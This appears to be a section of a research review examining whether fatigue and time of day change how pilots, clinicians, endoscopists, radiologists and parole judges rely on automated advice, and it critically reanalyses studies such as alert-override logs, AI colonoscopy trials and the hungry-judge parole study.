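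EASA now plans to focus on new cockpit technology for crews of two, including systems that monitor pilots' alertness. The US Army is working on a similar idea for helicopters, in which sensors would predict a decline in a pilot's performance and the aircraft would then automate more of the work. Kelley, Vogl and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological Monitoring Under Varied Conditions of Workload and Fatigue*, tested possible signals during sleep loss and found pupil size especially sensitive to fatigue. Earlier research suggests that pupils tend to shrink with fatigue but widen under a heavy workload, so the two effects could partly cancel out in a pilot who is both tired and busy.

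Such a system would also give the automation more to do when the pilot is least alert. That could prevent errors in flying the aircraft, but the tired pilot would have more automation to monitor and might have to take over if it failed.

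## Clinicians answering alerts and prompts late in a shift

Doctors and nurses get much of their automated help as short messages in a patient's electronic record, whereas pilots and drivers hand over continuous control of a machine. A primary care doctor may see dozens of these messages a day and deals with most in a click or two. The software logs each response with the time, so researchers can study millions of real decisions instead of those made by a few dozen volunteers. But the logs don't record how long the clinician slept, and researchers have rarely used them to find out whether clinicians checked anything before clicking.

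### How decision support reaches a clinician

Clinical decision support is software that uses a patient's data to advise on care. An interruptive alert stops the clinician mid-task, for example to warn that the drug she is ordering interacts with one the patient already takes. She must then change the order or override the alert. Reminders list care that is due, such as a vaccine, and usually appear when she opens the patient's record. An order prompt also prepares the order and asks her to accept or cancel it, a design known as active choice. A default fills in an option, such as a standard dose, that stands unless she changes it.

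Fatigue could make clinicians seem either more or less reliant on software, depending on which response takes less effort. A tired doctor who wants to save effort would leave a default unchanged even when it is wrong. That doctor would also override a drug alert even when it is right, because heeding it means finding another drug and perhaps explaining the change to the patient.

An override also doesn't mean that the clinician ignored the advice. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 times out of 1,243, most often saying that they would measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. If they meant what they said, many of them were starting to verify the advice. But some may just have picked the first plausible reason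 on the list, which would look the same in the log.

### Alert fatigue and tiredness

"Alert fatigue," the usual explanation for why clinicians override so many alerts, means that people respond less to alerts because they get so many, particularly useless ones. It has little to do with being tired. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also miss the alerts that matter. A doctor with that habit would override alerts as readily after a good night's sleep as at the end of a long day.

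*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One was overload, in which clinicians get too much information to pick out what matters. The other was desensitization, in which they stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. The study covered 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York. They received almost 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts between January 2010 and June 2013.

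The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. About a quarter of reminders were repeats. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeats when they had overridden the reminder the first time, and 52% when they had accepted it.

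Clinicians may have had time to act on only a certain amount of extra care per visit, however many reminders they received. This could explain the 30% figure without clinicians having become much less attentive. The typical clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit and accepted 19% of them, or about 0.6 per visit. With one more reminder and a 30% lower acceptance rate, she would accept about 14% of 4.2, which is still about 0.6. The comparison was also between clinicians who received different numbers of reminders, so it doesn't show how one clinician responds when she gets more reminders.

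Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitization. They followed six newly introduced reminders, and responses fell after an early peak for only one, a flu vaccine reminder. Later in the season, more patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. However, six is a small sample, and they cite an earlier study in which responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

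Ancker and colleagues found that workload made no difference to acceptance, but this is weak evidence against an effect of tiredness because they measured workload as the number of patients and visits per year. A doctor who works two exhausting days a week can have fewer visits in a year than a colleague who works five easy ones. The drug alerts also could not have revealed much about tiredness, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left almost no room for acceptance to fall.

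Tiredness and alert fatigue overlap when clinicians are short of time. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians blamed alert fatigue on time pressure and information overload as well as irrelevant and badly timed alerts. One described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and being asked to update the resuscitation status instead. A doctor running late has more reason to dismiss such a message, whether or not she is tired.

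### Alerts by hour of the day

A study of New York primary care gives the most direct evidence on how responses to alerts change over the day. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* (Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.85 million alerts that 512 clinicians received in two one-year periods, before and after the first wave of COVID-19. Clinicians acted on 14.65% of them. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether responses depended on the patient's race or sex, but they also included the time of the alert.

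During working hours, the odds that a clinician acted on an alert fell by about 3% each hour, after adjustment for the specific alert and clinician. The odds were therefore about 22% lower at 5 p.m. than at 8 a.m. If clinicians acted on 16% of alerts at 8 a.m., they would act on about 13% at 5 p.m. The differences by visit type were larger, with odds 28% lower at follow-up appointments and 32% lower at sick visits.

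This effect is small and goes against the idea that tired clinicians accept more of what the software suggests. Viswanadham and colleagues attributed it to congested workflow or too many alerts. Their model assumed that responses change at a steady rate through the day, so it can't show whether clinicians responded more after lunch. Nobody judged whether each alert was right, so the result could also reflect clinicians getting better at rejecting useless alerts as the day went on.

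The clock time of an alert only roughly indicates how long the clinician has been at work, and 97% of these alerts appeared between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. There seem to be no comparable figures for night shifts, when clinicians are sleepiest and often have fewer colleagues to ask. There also seem to be no figures on how often clinicians accept advice from newer AI systems by hour of shift.

### Vaccines and cancer screening

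Two studies from the University of Pennsylvania's health system examined care that doctors are supposed to offer routinely. *Variations in Influenza Vaccination by Clinic Appointment Time* (Kim, Day and colleagues, 2018) covered flu vaccination at 11 primary care practices over three winters, with 96,291 patients in the full sample. *Association of Primary Care Clinic Appointment Time With Clinician Ordering* (Hsiang, Mehta and colleagues, 2019) covered 33 practices, where 19,254 women were due for breast cancer screening and 33,468 people for colorectal screening. Both studies analysed time of day using each patient's first routine visit.

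| Outcome | 8 a.m. | 11 a.m. | Noon | Last hour studied | Adjusted odds ratio per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu vaccine ordered | 44% | 41.2% | 38.3% | 32.0% (4 p.m.) | 0.95 |
| Breast screening ordered | 63.7% | 48.7% | 56.2% | 47.8% (5 p.m.) | 0.94 |
| Breast screening completed within a year | 33.2% | 23.8% | 26.3% | 17.8% (5 p.m.) | 0.95 |
| Colorectal screening ordered | 36.5% | 31.3% | 34.4% | 23.4% (5 p.m.) | 0.94 |
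| Colorectal screening completed within a year | 28.0% | 23.6% | 25.6% | 17.8% (5 p.m.) | 0.97 |

An odds ratio of 0.95 means the odds fell by 5% with each hour. These declines are large enough to matter to patients. Patients who saw the doctor at 5 p.m. were less likely to have had the screening test even a year later, so doctors generally did not make up the missed orders at later visits.

Most of these figures describe what doctors did without much help from software. Before the last winter of the vaccination study, doctors had to remember to check whether a patient was due for the vaccine, raise it with the patient and place the order. A tired doctor who forgot these steps was not relying on an aid too much or too little.

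In the third winter, three of the 11 practices introduced an active-choice prompt. The software showed it to the medical assistant who checked the patient's vital signs before the doctor came in. If the assistant accepted, the software prepared an order for the doctor to review and sign. An earlier version at another practice had also prompted the doctors, who complained of alert fatigue, and staff were unsure who should respond.

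Vaccination at the three practices rose by 9.5 percentage points relative to the other practices, but it still declined over the day. At 4 p.m. the rate rose from 33% to 40%, about the 8 a.m. rate before the prompt. This gain was among the smallest of the day, although the prompt should have helped most in the late afternoon if the original decline happened because busy doctors forgot the vaccine. Perhaps the assistants tired too, or patients refused more often, or doctors left more of the prepared orders unsigned. Kim and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

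A prompt can affect screening orders more than the time of day does. *Association of an Active Choice Intervention in the Electronic Health Record* describes a similar prompt for cancer screening. At the practices that introduced it, the share of eligible patients given an order for breast screening rose from 68.8% to 87.5% in a year. The increase was 22.2 percentage points relative to the comparison practices, more than the fall in breast screening orders between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. in Hsiang and colleagues' study.

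### Antibiotics in the fourth hour

Doctors can also save effort by giving unnecessary treatment. Antibiotics do no good for a patient with a viral infection, but prescribing them can be quicker than explaining why she doesn't need them. Jeffrey Linder and colleagues examined this in a short 2014 paper, using 21,867 visits by adults with acute respiratory infections over 17 months (HealthDay, 2014). The visits were to 23 primary care practices (Kim and colleagues).

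The clinics ran in two sessions, from 8 a.m. to noon and from 1 to 5 p.m. According to Health Data Management's *Data Shows Docs Prescribe More Antibiotics Late in Day*, prescribing rose during each session, and about 5% more patients received antibiotics at the end of a session than at the beginning. Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians more likely to make mistakes in the afternoon* reports that doctors prescribed antibiotics at an overall rate of 44% and were 26% more likely to prescribe them in the fourth hour than in the first.

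The 5% and 26% figures are consistent if the first is a change in percentage points and the second is a change in odds. A rise from 42% to 47.5% of patients is 5.5 percentage points and raises the odds by about 25%. In everyday language, "26% more likely" would mean a rise from 42% to 53%, which is twice as large.

Linder thought doctors were getting worn down, and suggested shorter sessions, more breaks or even snacks. Many papers in this area attribute such patterns to decision fatigue, the idea that making many decisions depletes self-control. But nobody measured how tired the doctors were, and they had no automated advice to accept or reject, so the finding concerns their own prescribing habits.

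Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues (2026) did not find the same pattern in a much larger study, *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*. They analysed about two million visits to 317 doctors in Israeli military clinics, all on days when the doctor saw at least 20 patients. In almost 96,000 visits for upper respiratory infections, doctors prescribed antibiotics to 9.7% of patients at 8 a.m. and 8.8% at 4 p.m., a difference that could be due to chance. These doctors prescribed far fewer antibiotics than Linder's, so perhaps they had less of a habit to fall back on. Even so, if doctors generally prescribe more antibiotics when tired, a sample this large should have shown some increase.

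Other decisions by the military doctors did change during the day. They gave sick leave at 12.4% of visits at 8 a.m. and 8.0% at 4 p.m., while emergency referrals rose from 2.3% to 3.0%. Gutman and colleagues read both trends as signs of decision fatigue. But the kinds of patients probably also differed by time of day, since a soldier who wakes up with a fever will probably go first thing in the morning. Also, a doctor whose clinic is about to close can't keep a worrying patient under observation for a few hours.

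### What else changes between morning and evening

Sleepiness is a poor explanation for a decline during office hours. A doctor who got up at 7 a.m. has been awake for only ten hours at 5 p.m., and even people who are short of sleep tend to do better in the late afternoon than at 8 a.m. If short sleep caused these results, care should improve towards the end of the day. Hours of continuous work could still be a cause, but several other things also change over the day.

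The most obvious explanation other than fatigue is that doctors fall behind schedule. Suppose a doctor has 12 appointments in a morning and each runs three minutes over. By noon she is 36 minutes behind, and the easiest way to catch up is to leave screening for another visit. If she makes up the delay over lunch, she starts the afternoon on time and falls behind again. Running late would therefore make screening decline during each session and recover after lunch, the same pattern that researchers interpret as fatigue and rest. Clinics that record when each visit starts could separate the two explanations by comparing 11 a.m. visits on days when the doctor was on time with those on days when she was late.

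Patients also differ by hour. Hsiang and colleagues found that patients' recorded characteristics, such as age and insurance, were similar throughout the day. Kim and colleagues found that people who had the vaccine one winter did not book earlier appointments the next. Both checks are useful, but neither measures how rushed a patient is. A patient who comes at 5 p.m. after work may turn down a conversation about colonoscopy because they want to get home.

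Different clinicians may work at different times of day. If one doctor works only mornings and orders screening for 60% of eligible patients, while another works only afternoons and orders it for 40%, the clinic's rate falls by 20 percentage points at lunchtime although neither doctor has changed. Ancker and colleagues found that nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts, so a clinic that moved its nurse practitioners to the evening could appear to grow more attentive as the day went on. Response rates can also change if fewer medical assistants are there to respond to prompts at the end of the day.

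Hsiang and colleagues compared each clinician's visits at one hour with the same clinician's visits at other hours. The decline remained, which is good evidence that it isn't just due to who works when, but the recovery at noon mostly disappeared. In the raw figures, colorectal screening orders rose from 31.3% at 11 a.m. to 34.4% at noon. After adjustment, the odds relative to 8 a.m. were 0.64 at 11 a.m. and 0.56 at noon, so they were, if anything, still falling. For breast screening, the adjusted odds rose only from 0.55 to 0.60. Much of the apparent lunchtime recovery therefore seems to be due to which doctors and patients were there at noon.

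The adjusted figures don't fit a steady build-up of fatigue either. For breast screening, the odds fell by almost half between 8 and 11 a.m., rose slightly between noon and 3 p.m., and fell again at 4 p.m. Schedules running late and people wanting to leave would more easily explain this pattern.

An average can also hide large differences between doctors. *Time-of-day changes in physician clinical decision making* followed 20 outpatient physicians and found that only a minority showed significant changes with time of day in the number of tests they ordered or diagnoses they assessed per visit. Some doctors may be more sensitive to long hours, as some people are to sleep loss, or may just be worse at keeping to schedule.

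### The claim about the end of a shift

Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) make an often-repeated claim in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* that people are least likely to catch the errors of an imperfect decision support system when it has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once, and "they are at the end of their shift". Because the article is about medicine, a reader could easily assume that the claim comes from tests of clinicians at the end of their shifts.

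Challen and colleagues cite one source for their account of complacency, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). In it, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who was also one of the Berlin researchers, review earlier experiments. The review supports the part of the claim about doing several tasks at once.

The part about shifts seems to go back to an experiment by Robert Molloy and Parasuraman, *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (1996). They used a simulated flight task like the one that produced the classic evidence on complacency. One group tracked a target, managed fuel and monitored the engines at the same time. A second group only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task.

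The automation failed once during a 30-minute session. Among people doing all three flight tasks, more noticed the failure when it came in the first 10 minutes than in the last 10. Detection declined in the same way on the simple vigilance task, but people who only had to monitor the engines did equally well early and late.

The experiment measured the effect of time on task over half an hour. Its participants had not worked a shift, and the study did not deprive them of sleep. A decline within 30 minutes of unbroken monitoring can't be extrapolated to a ten-hour day in which a doctor walks between rooms, talks to patients and stops for lunch. Even within the half-hour, the decline depended on what else participants had to do.

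The claim could still be true of clinicians. The Berlin operators checked their aid more after 20 hours awake, but they had clear instructions to verify its diagnoses and little else to do, which is rarely the case on a hospital ward. The clinic studies can't settle the question because they recorded whether clinicians followed advice, but not whether the advice was wrong. A hospital could test the claim better by having pharmacists judge whether a random sample of alerts and recommendations were correct, without knowing what time each one appeared. It could then compare how often each clinician accepted the wrong ones in the first and last hours of their shifts, including night shifts.

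## Colonoscopy and image reading with AI over the working day

Some medical software analyzes the same image as the doctor and marks anything suspicious. It doesn't get tired, so it could make up for a doctor who notices less as the day goes on. But if detection stays steady only because the software finds what the doctor would have missed, the doctor is relying on it more, and its mistakes matter more.

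Colonoscopy provides the most direct evidence. The doctor passes a camera to the far end of the colon and looks for polyps while slowly withdrawing it. The polyps that matter most are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors can miss an adenoma because they don't notice it on the screen or because the camera never shows it.

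### Two aids in Wuhan

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, reanalysed two randomised trials with 1,780 patients at a hospital in Wuhan, China. One aid marked polyps on the screen. The other monitored how fast the doctor withdrew the camera and alerted the doctor to areas missed when the camera slipped. Doctors used one aid, both or neither for each patient.

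An examination counted as late if it ended in the last two hours of the morning session (11 a.m. to 1 p.m.) or of the afternoon session (3 to 5 p.m.). Without an aid, the detection rate was 13.7% early and 5.7% late. With any aid, it was 23.0% early and 22.1% late, and Lu and colleagues concluded that AI could eliminate the decline. (One line of the paper's summary has the unaided result the wrong way round.)

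The separate results for each aid are less tidy:

| Aid | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| Polyp marking only | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Speed monitor only | 19.5% | 20.0% |
| Both | 27.8% | 35.4% |

With polyp marking alone, detection fell by almost 11 percentage points over the working day, compared with 8 points without an aid. Only 268 patients had this aid alone, so the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but the result gives no sign that marking prevented the decline. Detection stayed steady only in the groups with the speed monitor.

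Doctors without an aid seem to have rushed. They withdrew the camera in under six minutes in 47% of early examinations and 57% of late ones, compared with 19% at both times in the aided groups. If the monitor kept doctors from rushing, it protected detection by making them search properly rather than by doing the search for them.

The conclusion also depends on how the day is divided, because the "early" group combines 8 a.m. with 1 p.m. The paper's hourly counts give an aided detection rate of 24.2% before 1 p.m. and 16.6% afterwards. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time, although this calculation doesn't adjust for differences between patients. Even with the aids, doctors seem to have found fewer adenomas in the afternoon.

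The unaided decline is also based on small numbers. Doctors found an adenoma in 2 of the 67 unaided examinations that ended between noon and 1 p.m., and in none of the 54 that ended after 4 p.m. Without those two hours, the late rate would have been 9.2%. Only six doctors performed the examinations in one trial and four in the other, so one or two people's habits before lunch could have had a large effect.

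### Other hospitals found different patterns

It isn't clear whether detection rates usually decline over the day. Lu and colleagues cite a study in which doctors working full days had a detection rate of 26.1% in the morning and 21.0% in the afternoon. They also cite studies in which shorter shifts or lighter schedules removed the decline. Healio's *Endoscopist fatigue does not affect adenoma detection rate for colonoscopy* (2017) reports on 76,445 colonoscopies in which the odds of finding an adenoma were practically the same in the morning and the afternoon (odds ratio 0.99).

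Two later studies of polyp-marking aids also did not reproduce the Wuhan pattern. Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues (2025), in *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, had four Danish centres alternate between two weeks with an aid and two weeks without. Among 795 patients, the unaided adenoma detection rate was 46.7% before noon and 46.3% after, so there was no decline for the aid to prevent. The aided rate was higher at both times, at 57.7% before noon and 61.9% after.

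In Montreal, adenoma detection declined over the working day only when doctors used the aid. Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection*, analysed 1,700 colonoscopies by their position in the doctor's daily schedule. With the aid, the detection rate fell from 49.9% in the first three procedures to 39.9% in later ones. Without it, the rate was 39.4% and then 40.9%. The aid's benefit disappeared after the third procedure, whereas the Wuhan result suggested it would grow.

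Huang and colleagues suggest the cause is alert fatigue, the usual explanation for overridden drug alerts. That would be disuse of the aid, but they don't report how often doctors dismissed a correct mark. The comparison also was not randomised. A rough test based on their published intervals gives a p-value of about 0.06 for the difference between the aided and unaided trends, so the difference could be due to chance.

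Some independent evidence suggests that false marks reduce an aid's benefit. *The Crying Wolf Effect in AI-Assisted Colonoscopy* describes a comparison of two aids in more than 3,000 patients. Doctors found adenomas in 50.4% of examinations with an aid whose false-positive rate was 0.6%, but in only 43.4% with one whose rate was 3.2%, about the same as with no aid (44.3%). The comparison doesn't show whether doctors ignored more marks late in the day.

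### Radiologists after a day's or a night's work

Radiologists also seem to miss more when tired, at least in experiments without AI. In Krupinski's *Long Radiology Workdays Reduce Detection and Accommodation Accuracy*, 40 radiologists and trainees looked for bone fractures before and after a day of clinical work. Their accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.852, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Do Long Radiology Workdays Affect Nodule Detection in Dynamic CT Interpretation?*, by Krupinski, Berbaum and Caldwell, found a similar decline for lung nodules. According to *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019), only the trainees got significantly worse in the nodule experiment, and a further experiment found no difference in how well tired and rested radiologists detected major fractures.

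The effect of a night shift looks larger. Hanna, Zygmont and colleagues (2018), in *The Effects of Fatigue from Overnight Shifts on Radiology Search Patterns*, tested 12 radiologists at 4 p.m. on a normal working day and at 8 a.m. after a nine-hour night shift. Each session had 20 X-rays, 15 of them with a fracture. The radiologists found 124 of 180 fractures (69%) in the afternoon and 108 (60%) after the night shift, and their false alarms rose from 4 to 7. The afternoon "rested" session came after eight hours of work, so the comparison probably understates how much worse radiologists perform after a night shift than when they are fresh.

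The tired radiologists looked at each X-ray for longer, about 36 seconds instead of 25, and moved their eyes around it more. But they took longer to reach the fracture, and they spent less time looking at the fractures they missed. Like the sleepy operators in Berlin, they put in more effort, but they did worse, perhaps because a subtle fracture is harder to recognise than a contradiction between a diagnosis and a gauge. A researcher who used viewing time to measure how carefully people check an AI's output could easily mistake slow, ineffective looking for extra care.

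Evidence from routine work is mixed. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe a study of 2.9 million examinations in which major errors were more common later in shifts. But *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* reports no more corrections to emergency reports at night than by day. The night staff had fewer reports to write per hour, which may have offset their tiredness.

### A million mammograms

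Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, ran by far the largest test of whether image readers lose vigilance in routine practice. In England, two experts examine each woman's mammograms, usually reading a batch in the same order. If both become less vigilant towards the end, they will tend to miss the same cancers. The researchers had the second expert read a randomly assigned half of the batches in the opposite order, so every woman in those batches should have had at least one reader who wasn't near the end.

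The trial included 1.19 million women and 360 readers. Changing the order made no difference, as readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order. Individual readers were as likely to find a cancer in the 40th case of a batch as in the first.

Batches typically took less than half an hour, but many readers worked through several without a break. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, therefore followed readers through as many as 200 cases. They found no measurable loss of sensitivity, the share of cancers that readers caught. Readers sped up from 74 to 55 seconds per case, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. Most of this drop came from recalling fewer women who did not have cancer.

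This is strong evidence against assuming that the vigilance decrement found in laboratories applies to every kind of monitoring. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader finishes with it, and these experts chose their own pace and breaks. However, the trial measured time on task, not sleep loss, and the readers had no AI to rely on.

The researchers think readers became less willing to call an image suspicious as they read more cases. In a Norwegian study they discuss, false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases, but the number of cancers found also fell slightly. With an AI, the same shift could make readers disagree more often when it flags an image and agree more often when it doesn't. They would seem to rely on it less for flagged images and more for the rest, even though their opinion of it hadn't changed.

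### What a flat detection rate can hide

Suppose an AI marks 90 of 100 lesions and misses 10. A radiologist working alone finds 70% of lesions early in the day and 60% late in the day, a difference similar to the one in Hanna and colleagues' experiment. With the AI, she accepts every correct mark. When she searches the rest of the image, she finds unmarked lesions at the same rate as when she works alone.

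| Reader | Marked lesions found (of 90) | Unmarked lesions found (of 10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, without AI | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Late, without AI | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Early, with AI, searches everywhere | 90 | 7 | 97 |
| Late, with AI, searches everywhere | 90 | 6 | 96 |
| Any time, with AI, looks only at marks | 90 | 0 | 90 |

If she keeps searching everywhere, her total falls by only one lesion, although her own detection has declined as much as before. She depends on the AI more late in the day, when it adds 36 lesions instead of 27, but she hasn't become complacent. If she looks only at the AI's marks, her total stays at exactly 90 all day, so her detection rate is steadiest when she has stopped searching for herself.

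She might also search everywhere in the morning but look only at the marks by late afternoon. Her total would fall from 97 to 90, still much better than the 60 she would find alone. Researchers running a trial would probably count this as a success for the AI, and in an important sense they would be right. But she would miss all ten unmarked lesions instead of four.

Whether a tired reader searches beyond the AI's marks matters most if the AI gets worse, for instance with a new scanner. If the AI marked only 60 of 100 lesions, a tired reader who still searched everywhere would find 84. One who looked only at the marks would find 60, no more than she would without AI. The gap may be smaller in practice, because the lesions an AI misses are probably often hard for people to find too.

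The adenoma detection rate hides even more than this example shows, because it counts patients rather than lesions. If a patient has two adenomas and the AI marks only one, the examination still counts as a success when the doctor finds only the marked one. The Navy sonar operators' steady hit rate could have hidden missed targets in a similar way.

A doctor who removed everything the AI marked could still have a high detection rate, because false marks don't lower it. In the Danish trial, the number of non-adenoma polyps found per examination rose from 0.47 to 0.58 with the AI. The share of patients who had only harmless tissue removed did not rise, but Lagström and colleagues do not break down either figure by time of day.

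### Wrong advice has not been tested on tired readers

No published study seems to vary both an AI's advice and the reader's fatigue. Researchers have tested the effect of wrong advice by itself, and it can be large. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers.

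*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar difference by experience. On scans that the AI had marked wrongly, inexperienced readers gave the all-clear in 23% of readings with AI and 63% without it. Very experienced readers gave it in 63% of readings with or without AI.

Trainees may therefore be especially at risk at night. Hanna and colleagues found that a night shift affected trainees more than it did senior radiologists, and note that trainees do most of the evening and weekend reading at teaching hospitals. But nobody has shown that fatigue makes trainees more likely to accept wrong advice from AI.

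Omission errors are harder to study because there is no wrong mark for the reader to accept or reject. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, German radiologists spent less time on mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal. This is sensible if the tags are reliable, but it leaves less time to notice a cancer that the AI missed. The English readers also sped up, but without missing measurably more cancers, so shorter viewing doesn't prove worse checking.

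Hanna and colleagues' experiment could test this with a modest change. The same radiologists could read X-rays with an AI's marks before and after a night shift, with some fractures left unmarked and some marks placed on healthy bone. The number of unmarked fractures they found would show how well they were still searching on their own.

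## Decision fatigue: the parole-board study and its retests

Nobody has yet tested whether tired radiologists accept more wrong advice from an AI. Decision fatigue is one reason to expect that they would, even if they had slept well. The argument has three parts:

- Making many decisions exhausts people.
- Exhausted people take the default.
- An automated recommendation is a default.

Any of these could be true without the others. The most famous evidence for the first two comes from parole hearings in Israel, which did not involve automation.

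### Parole rulings before and after a meal

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges over 50 days. Each judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, with two meal breaks that split the day into three sessions. Prisoners whose cases were heard at the start of a session got a favourable ruling about 65% of the time. That share fell almost to zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after the meal.

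Most prisoners were asking for parole, so a refusal kept things as they were. Refusing was also less work, as favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and refusals 5.2, and the written verdicts for favourable rulings were almost twice as long. The researchers suggested that repeated decisions had depleted the judges and led them to default to the easier option.

The researchers did not measure depletion, mood or hunger, and every break included food, so the study can't separate the effects of resting and eating. The number of cases since the break predicted rulings better than the number of minutes, which the researchers took as a hint that making decisions, rather than the passage of time, tired the judges. But the two measures were correlated (0.72), so this is weak evidence.

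The fall almost to zero also depends on late cases that few sessions reached. Over the first 80% of cases in each session, the drop is about 45 percentage points instead of 65, according to the paper's supplement. That would still be an alarming effect on people's freedom, and the boards seem to have been unaware of it. When the researchers showed 16 board members three possible patterns, none picked the real one.

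### Which cases come last?

Jeffrey Rachlinski, who studies judges' decisions at Cornell Law School, found the result too neat to be plausible. In a Nature article that Scientific American republished as *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice* (2011), he said the judges might have ordered their cases without the researchers realising it. Levav replied that the secretary of the proceedings had confirmed the order was arbitrary.

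Weinshall-Margel and Shapard made a more specific objection later that year, after interviewing people involved in the hearings, including a judge. They reported that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session and were less likely to get parole anyway. Judges might also try to finish all the cases from one prison before a break. Danziger and colleagues answered that the decline remained after they controlled for whether a prisoner had a lawyer. But according to Glöckner's *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016), they did not report whether the decline was still as large.

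Glöckner's own objection does not depend on a difference between early and late prisoners. He simulated a judge who hears cases in random order, decides each one correctly, and works in sessions of up to an hour. If the next case looks too long for the time left, she takes her break first.

When five minutes remain in a simulated session, about 46% of the cases that end in refusal are short enough to fit, but only 12% of those that end favourably are. Since 36% of all cases end favourably, only about 13% of the cases that fit will do so. Long cases, which more often end favourably, move to the start of the next session. Although the simulated judge never gets tired, her share of favourable rulings therefore falls steeply within each session and recovers after each break.

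The simulated judge must estimate in advance how long a case will take. Danziger and colleagues said that judges received the details only when the prisoner appeared, but Glöckner thought that surface cues, such as the amount of paperwork, might be enough. When he removed this foresight from the simulation, the decline in favorable rulings disappeared. A decline of about 15 percentage points returned when he dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original study had done for its graph, and made successive rulings slightly correlated.

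Glöckner estimated that scheduling could explain a drop of 15 to 45 points. Scheduling could not easily explain why judges were so favourable first thing in the morning, when no cases were left over from an earlier session that day.

### New data from the same setting

Two of the original researchers returned to the question in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025), which examines a different group of 804 parole rulings from the same setting. The share of prisoners granted parole fell from about 60% to 30% as a session went on, roughly half the original drop.

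They included the last cases in each session, which probably explains some of the difference. The two studies also treated postponements differently, with the original counting them as refusals and the new one leaving them out of its main analysis. Postponements became more common later in a session, so leaving them out could make the decline look smaller.

The new data allow a rough check on the objection about lawyers. Prisoners in the first three places were about 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer than those who came later, and prisoners with a lawyer were 18 points more likely to get parole. Multiplying the two gives about 3 points, far too little to explain the decline. Meier and colleagues also found a decline in both groups when they analysed prisoners with and without lawyers separately.

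Glöckner's explanation did not fit the new data well either. If judges saved long cases for after the break, cases should have been longer at the start of a session, but their length hardly changed. The decline also remained when the researchers removed the last five minutes of every session. It shrank but was still sizeable when they removed the first three or the last three cases.

These replies make it fairly likely that prisoners on these boards did worse when the judge saw them late in a session. But the replication is not independent, and it doesn't show that the judges were tired. Meier and colleagues list hunger, bad mood and fatigue as possible causes without choosing between them. They also cite a study of asylum judges, who heard at most five cases a day and were less likely to grant asylum to the earlier applicants, the opposite of the parole pattern.

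### Taking the default

Refusing parole maintains the status quo, but judges may have had other reasons to refuse. Meier and colleagues report that Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta reanalysed the original parole data and reproduced the main pattern. They found that the pattern did not entirely fit their formal model, in which judges fall back on the status quo, because judges who had just granted parole were more likely to grant it again.

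Car buyers provide a cleaner example of people accepting defaults. Danziger and colleagues describe field experiments that Levav, Heitmann, Herrmann and Iyengar published in 2010, in which German buyers chose a car's features one after another. Buyers were more likely to accept the manufacturer's default later in the sequence, especially if the earlier decisions had offered many alternatives.

Accepting a standard feature is closer to accepting an automated recommendation, because someone else selected the option in advance. But a standard feature isn't wrong in the way that a diagnosis can be. A buyer who has compared dozens of options may reasonably decide that the next feature isn't worth the trouble. According to Meier and colleagues, Augenblick and Nicholson found a similar pattern in voters, who chose the status quo more often on contests further down the ballot.

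*An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* describes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts, which found that financial analysts who issued many forecasts in a day became less accurate and relied more on rules of thumb. They also had less time for each forecast on those days, so they may have been rushed rather than tired.

None of these studies shows what people do when a recommendation conflicts with the status quo. If a program advised a judge to release a prisoner at the end of a long session, she might fall back on the status quo and refuse, or treat the advice as the default and agree. The parole study could have provided some evidence, because each judge sat with a criminologist and a social worker who gave professional advice, but the analysis did not include their recommendations.

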